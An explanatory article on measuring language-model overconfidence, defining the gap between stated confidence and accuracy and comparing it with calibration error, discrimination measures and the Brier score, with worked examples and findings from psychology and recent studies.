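# The overconfidence gap in language models: stated confidence minus accuracy as a safety measure

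## Asking a language model how sure it is

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that generate text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. When a user asks a model how likely its answer is to be right, it will usually give a percentage, called its stated confidence. To measure the overconfidence gap, researchers collect these percentages over hundreds or thousands of questions, mark the answers, and subtract the accuracy (the share of right answers) from the average stated confidence.

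*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) illustrates why confidence matters with two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one model is less confident on the 10% of answers it gets wrong, its users have some warning, but if the other is equally confident throughout, its mistakes look just like its right answers. The researchers also reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found scores on dozens of tests of ability and safety but no measure of whether confidence matched accuracy.

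### One question, one answer, one percentage

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. One of them asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured confidence by asking each model for its best guess followed by a confidence score between 0% and 100%, in a fixed format. In a hypothetical reply, the model answers "Michio Sugeno" and gives a confidence score of 85%.

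Another language model then grades each reply by comparing it with the question and the reference answer. A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. Other replies, including "I don't know", generally count as not attempted, but a partial answer can also be incorrect. If a model is asked to name Barack Obama's children, replying only "Malia" is incorrect, while replying "Malia" and expressing uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. They also estimated that about 3% of the questions are flawed, for example because they have two defensible answers, so a gap of two or three points on this test could come from the questions alone.

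*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026) reuses this prompt and reports that models from several families still state high confidence in wrong answers. When a model declines to answer, the confidence it states is almost always near zero.

### Calibration, and how to read the plot

A single reply cannot show whether the model was right to state 85% confidence, because answers with an 85% chance of being right are still wrong about one time in seven.

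Weather forecasters face the same difficulty, because one dry day doesn't show that a 70% chance of rain was wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on at every level. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from programmes in the United States that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. Forecasts can also be calibrated at some levels and not at others. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places and found that near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, while those below 30% or above 90% were not.

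Psychologists ran this test on people decades before language models existed. They asked trivia questions, had people state as a percentage how sure they were of each answer, and compared those percentages with how often the answers were right. Most people were overconfident.

Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that always states 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, even though its percentages don't help users decide which answers to double-check.

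Researchers usually show calibration by plotting accuracy against confidence. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and draw one point for each group. The point's horizontal position is the group's average stated confidence, and its height is the share of the group's answers that were right. If the model is calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, because the share of right answers is lower than the average stated confidence, and a point above it indicates underconfidence.

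*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on question answering. Almost all of the model's answers fell in the 90–100% confidence group. In that group, its stated confidence averaged about 98% and it was right about 82% of the time, so its point sits 98 across and 82 up, 16 percentage points below the diagonal. The other points on its plot hardly matter because they represent so few answers, which is why a careful plot also shows how many answers are in each group. With only 20 answers in a group, luck alone will often move the point up or down by ten percentage points.

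A single point can also represent all the answers together, and its distance below the diagonal is the overconfidence gap. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures to resolve in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model put its chance of resolving each one at 61.7% on average but resolved 10.3%, a gap of 51.4 percentage points.

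### Two other signals that go by the name of confidence

A model's stated confidence is text, generated in the same way whether the model writes "85" or "Michio Sugeno", and the number need not agree with anything else about the model. Researchers also use two other signals of confidence, which can give quite different numbers for the same answer.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in the answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because more factors are multiplied, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T pieces.

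Word probabilities work well when the answer is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the options appeared in the prompt with letters. Free answers are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model asked for the capital of France may produce "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and it is unclear how to get from the probability of each wording to a confidence in Paris. In an example from *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), the question was what type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The right answer scored 0.82 when worded as "Concave" but 0.59 as "Concave lens", the same score as the wrong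 answer "Convex".

According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers began asking models to state their confidence as a number in large part because most models in public use do not provide their word probabilities.

The other signal is agreement among repeated answers. Wei and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times, with random word choice switched on, and counted how often the most common answer came up. Accuracy rose with this frequency for every model they tested. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency roughly matched accuracy, even though the model's stated percentages were too high. Nakkiran and colleagues improved on this count by having another model group the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

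Measuring agreement takes many runs per question, and a model can repeat the same mistake very consistently. Agreement is also not clearly a better signal than stated confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the two on 50 hard science questions, using a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with being right, against 0.21 for stated confidence, but stated confidence was the better guide to which answers to discard. With so few questions, these differences could easily be noise.

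The overconfidence gap uses stated confidence because users, and other programs that act on a model's output, normally get only the text. They also react to refusals and to hedges such as "I think", but these give no percentage from which to subtract accuracy. Stated confidence can be a crude signal, however. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises earlier work in which small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were asked simply for a percentage. They gave one close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether their answers were right or wrong.

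### Before the attempt or after it

The timing of the question also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes in-advance confidence, which the model estimates before attempting a task, from after-the-fact confidence, which it gives after answering. With the SimpleQA prompt, the model gives its answer first and then its confidence, so the prompt measures after-the-fact confidence.

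A model's confidence before answering and its confidence afterwards are probabilities of different things. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training both kinds of estimate, defines the first as the chance of success given the question alone, and the second as the chance that a particular answer is right given the question, the reasoning and the answer. A model could reasonably give 60% before starting a sum and 95% after finishing it, or 10% if the working had gone badly.

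In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate their chance of solving a problem without solving it. After a separate attempt, a later prompt showed each model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. Kale scored the estimates by calibration error, the average gap between estimated probability and actual accuracy across groups of similar estimates, with larger groups counting for more. An error of 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's error fell from 0.48 before answering to 0.29 after. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error fell from 0.19 to 0.11 on mathematics but rose from 0.34 to 0.47 on the logic puzzles. Kale's *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) made a larger comparison, covering seven models and nine sets of questions. The later estimate was better in nearly all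 settings, mostly by modest amounts.

Seeing its own answer does not always make a model less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. Because the timing does not shift the gap in a consistent direction, gaps from estimates made before answering are not comparable with gaps from estimates made afterward.

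In-advance confidence is also awkward to collect from newer models, many of which write hidden reasoning before they reply. Such a model can solve the problem in its hidden reasoning and only then report its "in-advance" estimate. Barkan and colleagues therefore allowed no hidden reasoning on single-step tasks.

### Post-training, and a finding from 2023

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good replies and on feedback, including people's ratings of which replies they prefer.

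Post-training can make a model's calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's word probabilities on multiple-choice questions against its accuracy. The two matched closely before post-training but differed widely afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found much the same when they measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers. This measure was reliably calibrated in models without post-training, as long as they answered directly, but often miscalibrated in models with it.

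*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants on trivia, school science and questions built around common misconceptions. For most of them, the stated percentage was better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. On trivia, using stated percentages lowered GPT-4's calibration error from 0.078 to 0.024, and that of the older gpt-3.5-turbo from 0.140 to 0.068. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each often reduced the error further. On the science questions, gpt-3.5-turbo's error was 0.256 with the model's own probabilities, 0.234 with one guess and a percentage, and 0.065 with four guesses.

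The result was narrower than its later reputation suggests. Word probabilities were unavailable for most of these models, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten repeated answers. The comparison is therefore partly between stated confidence and agreement among those answers. Claude 1 did worse with stated percentages on two of the three question sets, and Llama-2 gave mixed results. All the questions were short and factual. Even when stated percentages were better calibrated, they could still have a large error, such as GPT-4's 0.350 on the misconception questions.

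Later work has not upheld the finding as a general rule. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated percentage fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its word probability. The average word-probability score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The same answers could therefore look underconfident or overconfident, and in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether stated confidence or word probability was better calibrated. The comparison also depends on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions and found that the two signals were about equally well calibrated in English, but that stated confidence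 was clearly worse in African languages, with an error of 0.561 against 0.429 for word probability.

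## The overconfidence gap and how it is calculated

Researchers can also calculate the overconfidence gap one question at a time. They score each answer as 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong, subtract that score from the stated confidence, and average the differences:

overconfidence gap = average of (stated confidence − outcome) = mean stated confidence − accuracy

The two forms are equal because the average of a set of differences is the difference between the averages. The gap is in percentage points, and it is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

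A right answer given with 95% confidence produces a difference of −5 points, and a wrong one produces +95. Over many questions, a perfectly calibrated model's differences average about zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four right. It stated confidence levels of 95%, 95%, 90% and 80% for the right answers, and 95%, 90%, 90%, 80%, 80% and 80% for the wrong ones. Its mean stated confidence is 87.5% and its accuracy is 40%, so the gap is 47.5 percentage points. The ten percentages add up to 8.75 expected right answers, compared with the 4 the model got.

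The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary between samples of ten similar questions. It equals the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. The ten differences here are −5, −5, −10, −20, 95, 90, 90, 80, 80 and 80. Their standard deviation is about 50 points, so the standard error is about 16 points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the accuracy, because the stated percentages all lie within 15 points of each other while each outcome is either 0% or 100%. With 1,000 similar questions, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The standard error covers only chance variation in the choice of questions, so a flawed answer key or an odd prompt can shift the gap by more than that.

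Mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the gap cannot exceed 100% minus accuracy, which is 60 points in this example. A model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 points, even if it states 100% confidence in every wrong answer. A small gap can therefore result from high accuracy, even if the model cannot recognise its mistakes. The small models described in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* state close to 100% confidence almost every time, so their gaps are near the maximum possible gap whatever their accuracy.

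### Origins in psychology

Psychologists measured calibration before they had a standard measure of overconfidence. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the measures then available and noted that none could distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. One measure, from 1961, averaged the size of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, much as researchers do for language models today.

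*The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) credits the signed measure to a 1977 paper by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. *Overconfidence*, a textbook chapter by Plous, describes two of the experiments from that paper. In one, people judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were 68% confident on average and right 53% of the time, a gap of 15 points. In the other, people read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were 65% confident on average and right 47% of the time, a gap of 18 points.

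Subtracting accuracy from confidence matters because a more confident group is not necessarily more overconfident, as a later experiment shows. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, gave 71 people 200 general-knowledge questions with two options each. They defined overconfidence as "the signed difference between the mean response and the proportion correct". The men were more confident than the women (76% against 72%) but also got more answers right (66% against 62%), so both groups had a gap of 10 points. To test whether people were overconfident because they misunderstood the probability scale, the researchers had about half of the participants read three pages of instructions that explained calibration in detail. The instructions had no significant effect on the gap.

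*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models. It takes the formula from *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999), which reports three experiments on people.

### Two kinds of calibration error

Unlike the overconfidence gap, calibration error ignores direction. Each group of answers on a calibration plot has its own overconfidence gap, *d*, and contains a share, *w*, of all the answers. Summing over the groups (Σ) gives three measures:

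- overconfidence gap = Σ *w* × *d*
- expected calibration error = Σ *w* × |*d*|, where |*d*| is the size of *d* without its sign
- root-mean-square calibration error = √(Σ *w* × *d*²)

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses the standard version of expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups that cover equal ranges of confidence. In the ten-answer example, the model used only three percentages, so each can have its own group.

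| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Group's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 2 | 66.7% | +28.3 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | +56.7 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 25.0% | +55.0 |

The expected calibration error is 0.3 × 28.3 + 0.3 × 56.7 + 0.4 × 55.0 = 47.5 points, the same as the overconfidence gap. The two are equal because all three groups are overconfident. An underconfident group would reduce the overconfidence gap but add to the expected calibration error, which uses the absolute value of each mismatch. The expected calibration error can therefore never be smaller than the size of the gap.

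The root-mean-square error is slightly larger here, at 49.1 points, because squaring gives extra weight to larger mismatches. It is never smaller than the expected error, because the average of the squared mismatches is never less than the square of the average mismatch. The two errors are equal only if every group is off by the same amount. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) proves a general form of these results for calibration errors based on any power from one upward.

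A large gap thus guarantees a large calibration error, but a large calibration error can occur with any gap, including zero.

The overconfidence gap is the same however researchers group the answers, but expected calibration error depends on the grouping. The error equals the size of the gap when all the answers form one group, and it stays the same or grows as researchers split the groups further. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proves that it cannot exceed the average size of the difference between stated confidence and correctness on individual questions, which is 55.5 points in the ten-answer example. This upper limit does not measure calibration, since it is 42 points even for a perfectly calibrated model that always states 70%.

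In groups with few answers, average confidence and accuracy can differ by chance. These differences tend to cancel in the overconfidence gap but add up in the expected error, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an expected error above zero on a small test. Very wide groups can make the expected error too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel before the absolute value is taken.

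### When the gap is zero but the model is miscalibrated

Suppose a model states 100% confidence in half of its answers and 40% in the other half, and 70% of the answers in each half are correct. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its overconfidence gap is zero. But it is overconfident by 30 points in the first half, where a user who relied on its answers would be wrong three times in ten, and underconfident by 30 points in the second. Its expected calibration error is therefore 30 points.

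Lichtenstein and Fischhoff describe a similar case in their long instructions. Two imaginary people, Paul and Baruch, each answer 100 questions, get 72 right and have a mean confidence of 72%. Paul is perfectly calibrated. Baruch is right 60% of the time when he says he is 50% confident and only 80% of the time when he says he is 100% confident. Both have a gap of zero, but Baruch's expected calibration error is 12 points.

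Overconfidence on one kind of question can also cancel out underconfidence on another. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an overall gap of only 2.7 points for a model's confidence scores. But in one category, 240 of the 270 answers had scores above 80%, and those answers were overconfident by 23 points. Underconfidence in other categories offset most of this. The overall figure would be badly misleading for anyone who used the model mainly for that category.

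The usual safeguard is to report the gap together with a calibration error. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends doing this with "expected signed calibration error", which other researchers introduced for models that detect an irregular heartbeat. That measure is the overconfidence gap with its sign reversed, because it subtracts confidence from accuracy in each group and then averages over the groups. For models that choose between two classes, *V-ECE* (2026) splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The parts add up to the whole error, and subtracting the underconfident part from the overconfident part gives the overconfidence gap. For the model that states 100% and 40%, each part would be 15 points.

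### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that psychologists call "overconfidence." Overestimation means thinking that one's performance is better than it is, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement means wrongly thinking that one did better than others, like a student who guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision means being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. To measure overprecision, researchers often ask for a range that has a 90% chance of containing some number, such as the length of the Nile. People's ranges are so narrow that they contain the right number less than half the time.

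Measuring confidence as a percentage for each question mixes overestimation with overprecision. If a model states 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, that figure overestimates its chance of success and also expresses too much certainty in its answers. Moore and Healy point out that overestimation and overprecision are identical under this method. It is the most popular method in the field, used in about 74% of studies of overestimation. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study of language models.

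Asking a model about a whole test can separate its estimate of its performance from its certainty about that estimate. A researcher could ask the model how many of 100 questions it got right and how certain it is of that total. A model that was 99% certain of scoring below 50 but scored 70 would have underestimated its performance and been too certain of its estimate, a combination that per-question percentages could not show.

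Because of this distinction, a result on one task may not carry over to another. Klayman and colleagues found little overall overconfidence when people chose between two answers, but pronounced overconfidence when they gave ranges. A model with a small gap on multiple-choice questions could likewise give far too narrow a range when forecasting a cost or a date. The overconfidence gap does not measure overplacement, which requires a comparison with other people or models.

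### Choices that change the number

The definition requires a readable answer and a single confidence percentage for every question. Some replies lack one or the other, so researchers have to decide what to do with them.

The simplest choice is to drop replies without a usable percentage. Michael and colleagues dropped replies they could not read, along with 54 in which the model hedged with phrases such as "maybe". They then kept only the questions for which every model gave a usable reply, which cut one set of law school admission test logic questions from 230 to 86. Using the same questions for every model makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set.

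Missing percentages make the gap uncertain. Suppose that 80% of replies contain a readable percentage and that these average 90%. The true mean could be anywhere from 72%, if the missing percentages would all have been 0%, to 92%, if they would all have been 100%. The gap is then uncertain by 20 points, and chance in the choice of questions adds to that uncertainty.

Refusals matter even more, because models that decline to answer usually state a confidence near zero. Suppose the model in the ten-answer example also declines ten further questions, each with a confidence of 0%. If the researchers leave out the refusals, the gap is still 47.5 points. If they count them as wrong answers, mean confidence falls to 43.75% and accuracy to 20%, so the gap halves to 23.75 points. Both figures can be useful, the first for the answers that users see and the second for all the questions asked. It is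 a mistake, however, to subtract the accuracy over all 20 questions from the mean confidence over the ten answered ones, which gives 67.5 points, because both averages must cover the same questions.

Leaving out refusals can also widen the gap. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would decline a question better than it predicted whether its answer was right. Dropping the declined questions therefore tends to remove low confidence scores more reliably than wrong answers.

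With multiple-choice questions, researchers can ask for one percentage for the chosen answer or a percentage for every option. Michael and colleagues asked for every option and took the one with the highest probability as the model's answer. If the probabilities did not add up to 100%, they divided each by the total. This step can change the result greatly when a model rates the options separately. If a model gives four options 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%, the total is 200%, and rescaling cuts its confidence in the first option from 90% to 45%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports average totals of about 135% to 315% for four options, depending on how the researchers measured confidence and whether the conversation presented the answer as the model's own or the user's.

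The format also limits how low confidence can go. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff told people to state their confidence as a percentage between 50% and 100%, because anyone who thought an option less than 50% likely should have picked the other one. The men in that experiment were right 66% of the time, so their gap could only be between −16 and +34 points. On a scale from 0% to 100%, it could have gone as low as −66. The men's gap of 10 points therefore can't be compared directly with the gap of a language model that can state any percentage.

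### An audit of small models

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their main results on confidence come from five models, each from a different developer. One of the tests was MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with ten options per question. The models answered the same 500 questions with each prompt. After each answer, they asked the model in a follow-up message for its confidence in that answer as a decimal between 0.0 and 1.0, so the study measured after-the-fact confidence.

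All five models were overconfident on MMLU-Pro. Their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the average probability they assigned to their chosen letter. The table gives the results as percentages and includes the ceiling on each gap, calculated from the accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Ceiling on the gap | Expected calibration error |
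|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7 | 60.0 | 77.3 | 62.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4 | 60.8 | 70.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9 | 67.3 | 74.1 | 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7 | 78.4 | 84.3 | 78.3 |

For four of the models, the gap and the expected calibration error match to within rounding, so nearly all of their miscalibration was overconfidence. Mistral-7B's gap was within two points of the ceiling, so it stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every question while getting almost three-quarters of them wrong.

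These gaps are too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 1,000 random samples from the original answers, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gap for each. For every combination of model and prompt they included, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps lay above zero.

The wording of the follow-up message mattered more. Requesting a percentage instead of a decimal changed the gaps for Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B by less than three points each, but it raised Phi-4-mini's from 60.8 to 70.0 points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.0 to 31.6. The Llama result is hard to interpret because only one prompt produced enough readable percentages, while three produced enough readable decimals.

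Unreadable replies were a problem for Mistral-7B as well. With the plainest prompt, a program could extract a number from only 42% of its replies on MMLU-Pro and 0.2% on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is positive or negative. When the instruction came before the question, the share on MMLU-Pro was 99.6%. The follow-up allowed only eight tokens (pieces of text), so a reply that began with a sentence could have been cut off before the number. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination of model, test and prompt in which fewer than 80% of replies were readable. Moving this threshold to 70% or 90% changed the average gaps on MMLU-Pro by at most two points, but the excluded replies could still have been less confident than the rest.

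Scoring errors can distort the gap as much as missing percentages. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, one prompt asked the models to reason step by step. The scoring program counted an answer as right only if the correct letter came at the start of the reply or of its last line, and it put average accuracy at 14%. When the researchers had each model add a final letter to the same reasoning, average accuracy was 81%. Using the 14% figure would have inflated the gap by more than 60 points. The same program scored the answers used to calculate the MMLU-Pro gaps. Those prompts did not ask for reasoning, but any right answers the program missed would have made the models look more overconfident than they were.

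## Why an overconfident model's confidence can still track its accuracy

The overconfidence gap compares two averages, so it doesn't show which answers received the most confidence. A model can be far too confident overall and still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found this combination in every model it tested on questions about software development. Accuracy was well below stated confidence but rose with it, so users could expect better results by keeping only the most confident answers. Coding agents show the same pattern.

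### Correlation, gamma and AUROC

Researchers have several measures of discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The most familiar is the confidence–accuracy correlation. This is Pearson's *r* between stated confidence and an outcome that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the outcome has only two values, the formula simplifies to:

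*r* = (mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ standard deviation of confidence

Here *p* is the accuracy. In the ten-answer example, which had a gap of 47.5 points, mean confidence was 90% for the four right answers and 85.8% for the six wrong ones, a difference of 4.17 points before rounding. The square root is 0.49 and the standard deviation of the ten percentages is 6.42 points, so *r* is 4.17 × 0.49 ÷ 6.42, or about 0.32. The highest possible value of *r* is 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

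Gamma and AUROC use only the order of the percentages. Both compare every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs in the example. The right answer has the higher confidence in 13 pairs and the lower confidence in 4, and the other 7 are ties. Gamma leaves out the ties:

gamma = (13 − 4) ÷ (13 + 4) = 0.53

AUROC counts each tie as half a success:

AUROC = (13 + 3.5) ÷ 24 = 0.69

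Someone who saw one right answer and one wrong answer, and always picked the more confident one, would choose correctly 69% of the time, tossing a coin for ties, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of correct choices equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw this curve, researchers use each confidence level as a cut-off and plot the share of right answers at or above it against the share of wrong answers at or above it.

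With so few answers, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.18, so a model whose confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones could easily score 0.69.

Shifting every percentage by the same number of points changes none of the three measures. Subtracting 47.5 points from each percentage in the example lowers mean confidence to 40%, which matches the accuracy, so the gap disappears. But the averages for right and wrong answers fall by the same amount and stay 4.17 points apart, and the spread of the percentages doesn't change, so *r* is still 0.32. No pair changes order, so gamma and AUROC stay the same too. Stretching the scale unevenly could change *r*, but it wouldn't change gamma or AUROC as long as the percentages stayed in order.

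### Why "calibration correlation" is a misleading name

Some researchers call *r* the "calibration correlation", and others use calibration and discrimination almost interchangeably. Wei and colleagues say their calibration plot for SimpleQA shows "the correlation" between stated confidence and accuracy. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) converts *r* into a score from 0 to 100 labelled "Confidence Calibration", although it explains that *r* is really a stand-in for discrimination. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) lists AUROC among the measures by which a model can appear well calibrated.

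Calibration requires confidence to equal accuracy at every level, while a positive correlation (*r*) only requires the two to rise together. A model that states 60% on half of its answers and 20% on the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half, is perfectly calibrated. Its mean confidence is 50% on right answers and 33.3% on wrong ones, and its *r* is only 0.41. A model that always states 95% when right and 85% when wrong has an *r* of 1, even though every one of its 85% answers is wrong. Using *r* as a calibration score would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order.

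### Across questions, across test sets and across models

A reported correlation is also ambiguous unless we know what each data point represents. If each point is one question, the correlation shows whether a model's confidence can help users decide which of its answers to check. If each point is a whole test set, it shows whether the model is more confident on test sets where it does better. If each point is a model, it shows whether more confident models are more accurate.

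Confidence can track accuracy across tests or models without tracking it across the questions within a test. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for every question on an easy test and gets 80% right, then states 40% for every question on a hard test and gets 40% right. The correlation across the two tests is perfect, but within either test the model's confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The same is true across models with different accuracies if each states its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. The correlation across models is perfect, but no model's confidence shows which of its answers are more likely to be right.

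*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying which answer a teenager had written, and their mean confidence ranged from 62.4% to 88.3%. Only Claude Fable 5 had a significantly positive correlation between confidence and accuracy across questions, and its *r* was just 0.12. A stated percentage was therefore a far better clue to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right. Pooling all six models' answers before calculating *r* would mix differences between models with differences between questions.

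A correlation found on one test may not hold on another. On 24 questions in Oliveira's study, the confidence of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rank correlation of 0.55 with correctness, tied for the highest of eight models. On 12 other factual questions, the same model stated 100% confidence eleven times and 95% once. Both tests were small. The first asked for confidence from 1 to 10 and the second from 0 to 100, which may explain part of the difference.

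*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) instead averaged each model's accuracy and expected calibration error over four prompts, then correlated the two. It found an *r* of −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, so higher accuracy went with lower error. This doesn't by itself show good calibration, because a model that always states the same high confidence would produce the same result, with its error shrinking as its accuracy rises. The paper therefore takes Claude's weaker correlation as a sign of better calibration.

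### How the Brier score combines the gap with discrimination

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better. Overconfidence and poor discrimination both raise the score, and *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) sets out a way to separate their effects.

Let *f* be the stated confidence and *y* the outcome. For any set of numbers, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Applied to the differences *f* − *y*, whose mean is the overconfidence gap, this gives:

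Brier score = gap² + variance of (*f* − *y*)

The variance of a difference equals the two separate variances minus twice the covariance, so:

Brier score = gap² + variance of confidence + variance of outcomes − 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive when confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. It equals the correlation *r* multiplied by the standard deviations of confidence and outcomes. The variance of outcomes, *p*(1 − *p*), depends only on the accuracy *p*.

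For the ten answers, the sum is 0.226 + 0.004 + 0.240 − 0.020 = 0.450. The gap accounts for about half of the score, and the model's weak discrimination lowers the score by only 0.020. Yates wrote that "the covariance indexes the heart of forecasting skill" because it reflects the ability to tell one case from another, while the gap could come from a general tendency to state high or low numbers.

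The same calculation works for forecasts that are too low. In an example from the documentation for Stata, a statistics program, the forecast chance of winning averages 47.9%, but the actual win rate is 65%. The forecasts still separate wins from losses well, with an *r* of 0.59 and an AUROC of 0.88. The squared gap between the average forecast and the win rate contributes only 0.029 of the Brier score of 0.183.

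### Two extreme models

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 40 right. Model A states 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Model B states 40% every time.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Mean stated confidence | 89% | 40% |
| Overconfidence gap | 49 points | 0 points |
| Expected calibration error | 53 points | 0 points |
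| *r* and gamma | 1 | undefined |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.4345 | 0.24 |

Model A's Brier score is 0.2401 + 0.0024 + 0.2400 − 0.0480 = 0.4345. Model B's is 0.24, because every term except the variance of outcomes is zero. B's *r* and gamma are undefined because its confidence never varies, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

Model B scores better on the gap, the calibration error and the Brier score. But someone who knew how model A's confidence related to its accuracy could accept every 95% answer, reject every 85% answer and never make a mistake. Model B's users could not tell from its confidence which 60 answers to reject.

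Examples like model A are common in the literature. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a person who is right 60% of the time and states 90% confidence for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a person who states 100% when right and 99% when wrong. This person's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, even though the person is massively overconfident.

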